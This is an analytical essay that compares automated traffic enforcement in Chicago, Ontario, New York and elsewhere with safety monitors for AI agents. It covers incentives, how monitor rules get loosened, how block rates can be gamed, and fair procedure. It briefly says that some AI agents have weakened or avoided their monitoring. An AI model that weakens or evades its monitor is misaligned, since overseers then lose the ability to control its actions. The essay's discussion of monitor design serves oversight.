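A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at a comfortable 10 feet per second squared needs a yellow light of 1 + 44/20, or 3.2 seconds, at 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second). At 37 miles per hour, the driver needs about 3.7 seconds. Chicago sets the yellow at three seconds where the speed limit is 30 or lower, according to the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement*. Some drivers will therefore be too close to stop comfortably when the light changes and too far away to get through in time. A longer yellow would prevent some of their violations but reduce the city's revenue from fines.

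### Neglect and bribery

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) looked into spikes in tickets at a dozen junctions. It found no evidence that the city or Redflex had manipulated the cameras to catch more drivers, but it could not rule this out because maintenance records were missing.

The review found plenty of neglect. At one junction in 2011, the speed that triggered the camera dropped from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph for about seven weeks, which produced 1,618 extra citations. At another, a broken detector may have missed 45,444 violations over four and a half years. At $100 each, those were worth about $4.5 million to the city, so greed is a poor explanation for leaving the detector broken. The transport department hadn't asked for the reports that might have revealed the faults, and it hadn't enforced Redflex's contractual duty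 to look for them.

From about 2003 to 2011, John Bills, a Chicago transportation official, helped Redflex win and expand its business in the city in return for bribes of cash, holidays and the use of a condo in Arizona. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay just over $2 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois (*Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*).

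Redflex passed much of the money through Bills's friend Martin O'Malley, whom it hired as a contractor. The company's chief executive, Karen Finley, signed a contract that raised O'Malley's pay as the city added cameras. She was sentenced to 30 months, according to the same office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*. One of the later deals covered nearly 250 more cameras and was worth $66 million, according to *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Convicted*.

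O'Malley's bonuses depended on the number of cameras, so a ban on paying contractors per ticket would still have left him with a reason to get more installed, whether or not the junctions needed them.

### A confusing fork in Foshan

At a fork on an expressway in Foshan, in southern China, cameras recorded 184,373 violations between 18 March 2020 and 1 April 2021, or about 485 a day. Most were illegal lane changes. One driver complained that the road had no dotted lines where cars in the left lanes could move across, and no signs telling drivers to change lanes in advance (Zheng, 2021, *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway*). If every violation had led to the usual 200-yuan fine, drivers would have paid about 37 million yuan ($5.7 million).

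The police denied online rumours of more than 620,000 violations. Somebody posted a drone video that appeared to show 27 vehicles breaking the rules in three minutes. The provincial government sent a task force, and within days the authorities had painted dotted lines and added an alternative lane and clear signs.

There is no evidence that anyone designed the fork to raise money. But the cameras had reported hundreds of violations a day for a year, and the road changed only after a public outcry. When so many people break a rule in the same place, an engineer should examine the road there. A provider should likewise investigate if one rule accounts for a large share of its agents' violations.

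### What cities tried

Washington State forbids cities to pay their camera contractors a share of the fines. Suppose a contractor earned $10 for each ticket and had to screen 1,000 doubtful events. It would earn $10,000 by approving them all and nothing by rejecting them. It would also earn less if the cameras deterred violations. The New York City Comptroller found that the average speed camera site produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than ten in 2022. At $10 a notice, the contractor's income per site would have fallen by more than 90%. Some of the drop in notices may have come from the city adding cameras on calmer streets.

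New York avoids this problem by paying its contractor a flat fee for each active camera, plus the cost of installing or moving cameras. This creates a different risk, because the contractor earns the same from a camera that works badly. The Comptroller's auditors found that the city had overpaid by $107,483 for cameras that were inactive or offline or had been moved. The city could not check the contractor's invoices because they did not list the cameras. The overpayment was small for a programme that collected $255 million in 2022, and it is much easier to correct than a batch of wrongful fines.

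Some governments, such as New South Wales, put camera fines into a road safety fund so that the money can't cover shortfalls in the general budget. Some incentive remains, because the officials who run the safety programmes have more to spend when drivers break more rules. The profits may also be smaller than drivers suspect. In a study for the RAC Foundation, Allsop found that only £4 of each £60 British penalty in 2006–7 remained after paying for the cameras.

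Published site criteria make it harder to put cameras wherever they would raise the most money. Chicago says it gives priority to junctions with many right-angle crashes, the kind that red-light running usually causes. In New York, state law requires the city to consider speeds and crash history, and auditors checked that it had. They also picked five high-ranking streets without cameras and asked why they had none. The city could explain each case, for example by pointing to a speed bump or a nearby camera. This is fairly good evidence that the criteria governed where the cameras went.

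After the inspector general's review, Chicago promised to publish its ticketing rules and set up a system to warn the contractor's staff about spikes in tickets, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT Tells Council Improved Red Light Cameras Might Mean More Tickets* (2014). City staff would also watch the data. The inspector general praised the response, but nobody could know yet whether the warnings would catch the next fault.

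### A monitor whose maker charges by use

Some AI agents have weakened or avoided their monitoring, but the companies and people around a monitor have incentives of their own.

AI providers often charge by use, and the same company may sell both the agent and its monitor, whereas Redflex supplied traffic cameras but not cars. Suppose a provider earns five cents whenever an agent acts and one cent whenever the monitor checks an action. A wrong block that causes three retries earns it another 18 cents, while halting a run that would have continued for 200 more actions costs it $12. The provider therefore gains from a monitor that often blocks actions but rarely ends a run. A provider that cares about its reputation may never act on this incentive, but customers can't easily tell whether a provider is acting on it.

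The matching remedy from traffic enforcement is a flat fee, which for AI agents could be a monthly charge per agent. It transfers in part. The provider would no longer profit from extra checks, but each check would now cost it money, so it might cut costs by using a cheaper model or exempting more actions. To detect this, customers could run known violations through the monitor in a test environment and pay the full fee only if it caught enough of them. Such tests are much easier to run on software than on a road, where somebody would have to drive dangerously.

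### Amazon and Perplexity

A company that controls a platform may have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

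Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It argued that Perplexity's Comet made shopping worse, put customers' privacy at risk and forced Amazon to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

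In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that users' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An appeals court paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. It reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It also thought the order would burden Perplexity and hold back a new technology, but it limited its ruling to the evidence so far, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The case then went back to the district court.

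Both companies' accounts of Amazon's motives could be true. A shop has good reasons to want to know which visitors are software, and Amazon also earns money from advertisements that a shopping agent may ignore. A block looks the same for either reason. Perplexity's refusal to label its agent is like a driver covering a number plate, except that the label would have led to a block even if the agent had done nothing harmful.

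Of the remedies used in traffic enforcement, published criteria fit this problem most closely. A platform could state which acts lead to a block, such as placing orders without the user's confirmation, and apply the same rules to its own agents. In return, outside agents would have to identify themselves. An auditor could then look for cases where the platform's own agents broke a rule without consequences, much as New York's auditors looked for dangerous streets without cameras. The auditor would need records that the platform can't alter, because a platform could delete its own agents' violations, as the dishonest host did in the simulated town.

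This remedy can work for AI agents only if somebody can impose it on the platforms. State law binds New York's transportation department, but a private platform writes its own terms and can change them. Competition law or a contract between large companies might create the obligation, but a small developer has little power to negotiate such a contract.

### Operators in a hurry

An operator's staff may loosen a monitor's rules to finish their work. Suppose an exception would save an employee two hours this week but carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $500, probably more than two hours of her time is worth. But she would meet her deadline and the company would bear any loss, so she has reason to make the exception anyway.

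Chicago made a similar change when it accepted 2.9-second yellow lights. Its later remedy, publishing the rules and watching for spikes, applies well to AI agents. Software can record who loosened a rule, when and for how long. It can also require approval from someone who isn't under the same deadline, and compare the agent's behaviour before and after the change. A company doesn't need to make its rules public, as long as the people responsible for the agent can see them.

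But approval has to be quick. If an employee has to wait a day for permission to run one command, she may turn the monitor off instead. Exceptions that expire after the task would give her what she needs without loosening the rule for everyone else.

An operator might also copy the trade in licence points. If a provider suspends accounts after a set number of violations, an operator near the limit could move its risky work to another account. The remedy proposed in New South Wales, moving the points back to the real offender, would work if the provider had verified who owned both accounts. It would fail if the operator had rented a stranger's account, unless payment records or the agents' instructions revealed the arrangement.

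### The block rate as a target

Companies like to measure their monitors, and the share of actions blocked is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show how accurate a monitor is. Suppose two monitors each check 10,000 actions, ten of which are violations, and each blocks 50, or 0.5%. One catches nine violations and blocks 41 harmless actions, while the other catches two violations and blocks 48 harmless actions.

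Engineers can lower the block rate by letting more violations through if managers reward a low rate, or raise it by blocking more harmless commands if managers take a high rate as proof of vigilance. Either change would improve the number without making the agent safer, much as drivers slow down for a camera and speed up once they pass it.

Average-speed cameras offer one remedy that transfers well to AI agents. As well as checking each action, a monitor can check a run's total spending or the total amount of data it sent out. These totals cover more of what the operator cares about, though a run can stay within the limit on every total and still do harm.

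Cities can count crashes as well as tickets. New York's auditors sampled 45 crashes and found that only eight had happened near a speed camera. That is weak evidence for the cameras unless we know how much of the city's traffic passes near one, but the contractor had no control over the crash records. Harm caused by agents is harder to count, because police record many crashes whether or not a camera is nearby, while an agent's improper deletion may go unnoticed for months. An operator therefore has to search for harm, for instance by having people examine a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. The team that adjusts the monitor shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which runs are in it.

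## Why people accept or reject penalties issued by machines

In November 2025 Ontario banned the municipal speed cameras it had authorised in 2017. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* justifies the ban by citing the cost of the tickets and the weeks drivers wait to receive them. It does not claim that the cameras measured speeds incorrectly.

A penalty has legitimacy if people are willing to accept it as rightly imposed, whether or not it is accurate. A driver may agree that she was doing 62 km/h in a 50 zone and still think the city had no right to fine her. Another may pay a mistaken fine without resentment because he trusts the camera.

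### Accepting the rule and accepting the camera

Drivers may pay a fine without accepting it. *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) uses the criminologist Justice Tankebe's definition of legitimacy. Tankebe pointed out that people may obey out of fear or powerlessness, so he counts a feeling of obligation as only one part of legitimacy. The others are whether the law fits people's values, whether the procedure is fair, whether the outcomes are fair, and whether enforcement works. By this standard, Western Australia's road safety minister had weak grounds for treating unchallenged fines as a sign that drivers accepted them.

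Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios surveyed 1,168 Australian drivers, who rated outcomes from visible cameras as fairer than those from hidden ones (2.78 versus 2.50 on a four-point scale). They also thought visible cameras worked much better (4.50 versus 2.86 out of 7). Studies of actual driving suggest that hidden cameras can reduce speeding at least as well, so following the public's preference may make roads somewhat less safe.

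In one survey, drivers who thought the speeding law reflected their values, or that obeying it was right, reported less speeding. Their opinions of the cameras made no clear difference to this. The survey relied on drivers' own reports, and some may respect the limit less because they like to speed. Still, the result suggests that improving the cameras will not win over people who object to the rule.

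Many people regard speeding as minor. Ralph found in *Seeing Speed Clearly* that most respondents considered it much less dangerous than drunk or distracted driving, especially on main roads. An operator who thinks a rule for AI agents is pointless will probably resent even an accurate sanction for breaking it.

### Fined by an officer or by a camera

Researchers who study procedural justice look at how an authority treats people, apart from what it decides. They usually ask whether people can give their side (voice), whether the authority treats everyone alike (neutrality), whether it is respectful, and whether its motives seem trustworthy.

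Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, found that British drivers considered speed cameras unfair because a camera could not take account of their circumstances or their skill at the wheel. They thought so despite the cameras' consistency, which ought to count in their favour on neutrality. Some of what these drivers called fairness was leniency towards themselves. A driver with a sick child in the car has a good claim to leniency, unlike one who merely thinks he drives well.

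In *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 292 Australian drivers to imagine being fined for using a phone, once by a police officer and once by a camera. On a five-point scale, drivers rated the officer's fairness at 4.12 and the camera's at 3.87. They also expected the officer to listen better and be more respectful and polite, and they had more confidence in the officer's decision.

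The gaps were small, with effect sizes from 0.22 to 0.34. An effect size here is the average difference between two ratings divided by how much that difference varied from driver to driver, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Drivers still rated the camera as reasonably fair. Only nine of them reported a phone fine from either source, so the survey mostly measures what people expect. Many of the drivers were students or had been recruited through social media.

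Drivers saw a difference in how well anyone would listen to their views, but not in their opportunity to express them. An appeal form may give people that opportunity without convincing them that their views will matter. The same could be true of an "appeal" button on an AI provider's notice that it has suspended an account.

Drivers who get to explain themselves may still be fined. Truelove and colleagues also interviewed 26 Queensland police officers, who said they asked drivers about emergencies but often issued the fine anyway, because police policy treats phone use as a life-or-death offence. One driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died, but gave up and asked for the ticket when the officer requested her name and the hospital.

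Written reasons can help even without a conversation. In 2017 Queensland added a letter to the speeding notices of about half of 16,155 drivers, in randomly chosen batches. The letter explained how many people die because of speeding, how officials set speed limits and how the state spends the fines. Truelove and colleagues report that drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to commit another speeding offence within a year.

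The letter had no clear effect on younger drivers. The trial also cannot show whether drivers responded to fairer treatment or to the reminder that speeding kills. But it measured later offences instead of opinions, and a page of explanation is one of the cheapest ways to improve a penalty. An AI provider could likewise explain in its notices to operators what harm the broken rule is meant to prevent.

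### Ontario's ban

Toronto started with 50 speed cameras in January 2020 and had 150 by early 2025. More than 90% of the original sites were next to schools. SickKids hospital and Toronto Metropolitan University studied 250 school zones between July 2020 and December 2022. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that the share of vehicles speeding fell by 45% and the number going at least 20 km/h over the limit fell by 88%. Speeding returned to its earlier level when the city moved the cameras.

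The city helped fund the study, which did not measure injuries and overlapped with the pandemic, when traffic was unusual. But speeds fell when cameras were installed and rose when they were removed, so the pandemic probably does not explain most of the change.

Meanwhile, some residents had begun destroying the cameras. The city counted 325 acts of vandalism in the first months of 2025, according to CP24's *More than 300 Toronto speed cameras have been vandalized this year* (2025). Vandals repeatedly cut down a camera on Parkside Drive that had issued more than 66,000 tickets. In September, vandals damaged 16 cameras in one night, according to Global News' *16 Toronto speed cameras damaged overnight, police say* (2025). The vandalism shows that some people were furious, but not how many, since a few people could have done all of it.

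Later that month the premier, Doug Ford, announced the ban and called the cameras a "cash grab", according to CP24 (2025). His government pointed to one Toronto camera that had raised C$7 million, and to 30,000 tickets in three weeks in the city of Vaughan. It also argued that a ticket arriving weeks later does not stop anyone from speeding at the time. It offered cities C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and more policing.

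The argument about late tickets has some merit when a driver is caught several times before the first ticket arrives. But the hospital-led study found that speeds fell anyway, presumably because drivers learned where the cameras were or expected a fine.

*Feeling the need for speed* (The Pointer, 2026) reports that twenty-two mayors and municipal officials cited that study in a letter asking the province to reconsider. The province's four school board associations also defended the cameras, according to one of them (OPSBA, 2025).

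Toronto's defence partly supported Ford's complaint. The city asked the province to replace C$35.1 million in camera fines that had paid for crossing guards and traffic police. Toronto issued about C$40 million in camera fines in 2024, according to CJME. Spending the money on children's safety is easy to defend, but it left the city with a large bill that it could pay only if drivers kept speeding.

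The ban did not reflect broad public opposition to the cameras. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) reports a poll of 853 Ontario adults, taken about two weeks after the cameras stopped, in which 49% called the ban the wrong move and 38% the right one. Among people who had voted for Ford's party, 60% supported the ban, compared with 21% of Liberal voters and 23% of voters for the left-wing NDP. Voters may have taken their view of the cameras from their party, or people who disliked cameras may already have been more likely to vote for Ford.

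### Speeds after the ban

City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites before and after the ban. The share of vehicles at least 11 km/h over the limit roughly quadrupled:

| Speed limit | Sites | With cameras | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
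| All | 104 | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The share of vehicles exceeding the limit by any amount rose from about 20% with the cameras to 44% without them. Speeding was therefore 53% less common with the cameras, which is close to the hospital-led study's 45%.

The "before" speeds came from the cameras and the "after" speeds from three-day surveys, but city staff compared the two methods and found a difference of less than 1 km/h. The before-and-after comparison has no control group of streets that never had cameras. Even so, typical speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase.

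In Ottawa, the share of drivers obeying the limit at former camera sites fell from 87% to 41% within three months, according to Helmer (2026), in *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back*. In Wellington County, which had run seven cameras for ten months, speeds rose only "modestly", according to York, in *Data shows speeds increased 'modestly' after province outlawed speed cameras*.

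The figures on deaths don't yet support either side. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, and between 16 and 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. CP24's comparison left out the earliest of those years, when cameras were running and there were also 25. Only two of the latest collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. The city says it needs a longer period to judge.

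Ontario's transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, responded to the new speed data by arguing that a speed bump works every time. He is right that a bump does not depend on anyone accepting a fine. But cities have to build the bumps first, and bumps are poorly suited to main roads that carry buses and ambulances.

### New York and Philadelphia

New York's speed cameras have kept their political support for longer than Ontario's. The state legislature has repeatedly renewed the programme since 2014, and in 2025 extended the city's authority until 2030. New York's revenue was about $30 per resident in 2022, and Toronto's fines were about C$13 per resident in 2024, so revenue alone cannot explain why Ontario ended its programme and New York did not.

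New York's flat $50 fine, with no licence points, is milder than many penalties. Location explains little of the difference between New York and Toronto, since Toronto's cameras were also mostly near schools. The number of covered plates in New York shows that some drivers remain unhappy with the cameras, even though legislators renewed the programme.

Philadelphia kept its speed camera programme after a large mistake. The city's parking authority had to refund more than $1.2 million to over 12,000 drivers, about $100 each, because of a problem with signs on North Broad Street, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia Parking Authority refunds more than $1 million in speed camera violations*.

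### Bexar County's unlawful tickets

In early 2025 a constable in Bexar County, Texas, began mailing speeding tickets based on a laser scanner with a camera. The vendor had given his office the scanner for free, and the county's commissioners did not know about it. According to the San Antonio Report, the system produced 516 tickets in about six weeks before the local court stopped processing them over doubts about their legality.

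Constable Mark Vojvodich said a person reviewed the images before the tickets went out, according to KSAT's *Bexar County constable loses battle to use controversial camera ticketing system* (2026). In February 2026 the Texas Attorney General nonetheless concluded that a constable has no authority to use a camera ticketing system to issue speeding tickets by mail.

The county moved to dismiss all 516 tickets. By then 57 drivers had paid, taken a safety course or accepted a deferred penalty. The commissioners approved $11,480 in refunds, and the county asked the state to reverse 31 convictions. This was fairer than Canberra's treatment of drivers who had already paid. But one commissioner, Rebeca Clay-Flores, pointed out that a refund does not replace a day's pay for someone who took time off work over a ticket.

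A provider could make the constable's mistake by letting a team install a monitor and suspend accounts before anyone checks whether the customer contract allows it. Careful review of each suspension would not correct that mistake.

### Who pays Chicago's fines

Cameras that apply the same rule to every car can still burden some neighbourhoods more than others. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica analysed millions of Chicago camera tickets and found that households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes had received them at about twice the rate of households in mostly white postcodes. This was partly because cameras on wide streets issued more tickets, and many of the cameras that issued the most were in Black neighbourhoods, where drivers had more room to speed and fewer pedestrians to slow them down.

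A flat fine also takes a larger share of a poorer person's income. A $100 ticket is a fifth of a week's pay for someone who earns $500 a week and a twenty-fifth for someone who earns $2,500. If the first driver can't pay on time, late fees widen the gap.

Supporters reply that a camera cannot see a driver's race, whereas an officer can decide whom to stop. In Rutgers' *Automated speed cameras improved road safety in NYC*, Jonathan Ben-Menachem, a co-author of a study of New York's cameras, presents them as a way to improve safety without biased or harmful police encounters. Without cameras, there may also be very little enforcement. Bernal, Horiike and Mills report in *Balancing Safety and Equity in Traffic Enforcement* that police traffic stops in Oakland, California, have fallen steeply since 2020.

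Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. A camera removes an officer's bias about whom to stop, but people still decide where to put the camera, how wide to make the road and how large to set the fine. Chicago could keep the cameras and either narrow the streets or lower the fines for people with low incomes.

Rules for AI agents can have uneven effects in the same way. Suppose a monitor blocks anything that resembles hacking. A security firm whose agents test its customers' defences would face far more mistaken blocks than a florist, even if the monitor applied the same threshold to both.

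### Testing the common explanations

People often blame the rejection of cameras on one of five causes. Each fits some of these cases and fails in others:

| Explanation | Case that fits | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Baltimore, which took its faulty cameras offline | Ontario, whose government did not allege any |
| Revenue | Ontario's "cash grab" | New York, which collects more per resident |
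| Lack of warning | Ontario's complaint about late tickets | Western Australia, which warned drivers for eight months |
| Unfair burden | Western Australia's fines for passengers' seatbelts | Chicago, which kept its cameras despite unequal fines |
| Absence of a person | Bexar County's tickets by mail | New York, which also sends tickets by mail |

So none of the five is enough on its own to end a programme, though the cases can't show how much each contributes. Chicago is also a weak counterexample, because a city may keep an unfair programme when the people who bear most of the burden have little political influence.

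The severity of the penalty may explain some of the difference in acceptance between programmes, because a heavy penalty gives people a reason to look closely at a programme's other faults. Western Australia's seatbelt penalty is far heavier than New York's speeding fine, and a driver can receive it because of a passenger's belt she could not see.

Distrust can also spread from one technology to another. According to a July 2026 headline on Streetsblog SF's *Automated Enforcement* page, the backlash against Flock, a surveillance company that makes license-plate readers, was endangering traffic cameras. Similarly, if an AI provider uses its safety monitor to collect commercial data, customers could stop trusting the monitor's blocks, even if those blocks are accurate.

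### Whose acceptance matters for agents

A sanction on an agent harms its operator, which can switch to another provider. The user whose work stops may be someone else, such as an employee who did not choose the agent, the provider or the rules. Third parties, such as the customers whose data an agent handles and the companies whose systems it enters, may want the monitor to be stricter.

Providers will hear mostly from operators and users. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 100 employees and also stops one leak that would have exposed 10,000 customers. The provider might receive 100 complaints and no thanks, because the customers never learn they were at risk. A provider that adjusted the monitor according to complaints would make it too lenient.

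In Ontario, school boards could speak for the children near the cameras, but they still failed to keep the cameras in place. People whom an agent might harm seldom have an organisation to speak for them. A provider could ask some of these people, or a consumer group, to help set the rules and review a sample of the actions the monitor allowed.

### How users have reacted to automatic restrictions

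Many Claude Code users switch off approval prompts. They may accept the rules but dislike the interruptions, in which case they might leave on a monitor that rarely interrupts.

Switching a user to another model can cause more anger than blocking a request. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive ChatGPT conversations from the model a user had chosen to a different one. Some subscribers accused the company of treating adults like children. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but a user who didn't notice the switch had no reason to ask.

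OpenAI applied a similar measure to programmers in February 2026. When its software detected possible hacking in a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, it could send the request to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. Some developers complained that they had received worse answers without being told why. Users can see when a command is blocked, but if they don't know about a downgrade, they may look for a fault in their own work.

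In January 2026 Anthropic blocked third-party coding tools from using its consumer subscriptions, which cost heavy users much less than paying per use. Its software also banned some accounts by mistake. VentureBeat reported that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, acknowledged the errors and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

Reversing the bans addressed the complaint about accuracy, but many developers objected to the rule itself. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the programming framework Ruby on Rails, called it hostile to customers. These developers suspected that Anthropic was protecting its revenue, much as Ontario's drivers suspected their cities. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in how customers used a discounted subscription, but that interest was commercial. Using the same software to enforce a commercial rule and to catch dangerous behaviour gives people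 a reason to doubt both kinds of enforcement.

These episodes come from public complaints, which over-represent angry users, and most concern people using a model directly. They show what users object to but not how many would accept a well-explained restriction. A provider could find out by randomly varying its notices, as Queensland did with its letter, and counting appeals, cancellations and repeat violations. Appeals alone would be ambiguous, because a rise may reflect less trust rather than more mistakes. *Caught in Their Own Speed Trap* (Ward, Nobles and colleagues, 2011) studied a rural town where a billboard called the local speed enforcement a trap, and found that drivers who had seen the billboard were more likely to contest their tickets.

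### Fair procedure for something that is not a person

One could argue that an agent needs no fair procedure, because a hearing shows respect for the person accused and an agent is a tool with no dignity to respect. An engineer can switch off a faulty lift without a hearing. The argument is persuasive for halting an agent, and skipping hearings would spare providers the cost of millions of pointless ones.

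The loss from a sanction on an AI agent usually falls on a person or on a company made up of people. If a provider suspends an agent that runs a small firm's payroll, the firm's employees may not get paid. They can reasonably expect notice, reasons and someone who will listen, even if the agent cannot.

A fair procedure also uncovers mistakes, as one driver's challenge did in England. This benefit does not depend on whether the agent is a person. An operator who sees why an agent was blocked may notice an outdated permission that the provider missed.

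How much procedure a provider needs depends on what hearings are for. If they matter only because they find errors, the provider can review a sample of routine blocks. If they are also a way of showing people respect, the provider has to offer one to every operator who faces a serious loss, even when the operator's case will almost certainly fail. Operators already have a claim to be heard, and the agent might have one too if, as some philosophers think possible, future AI systems have interests of their own.
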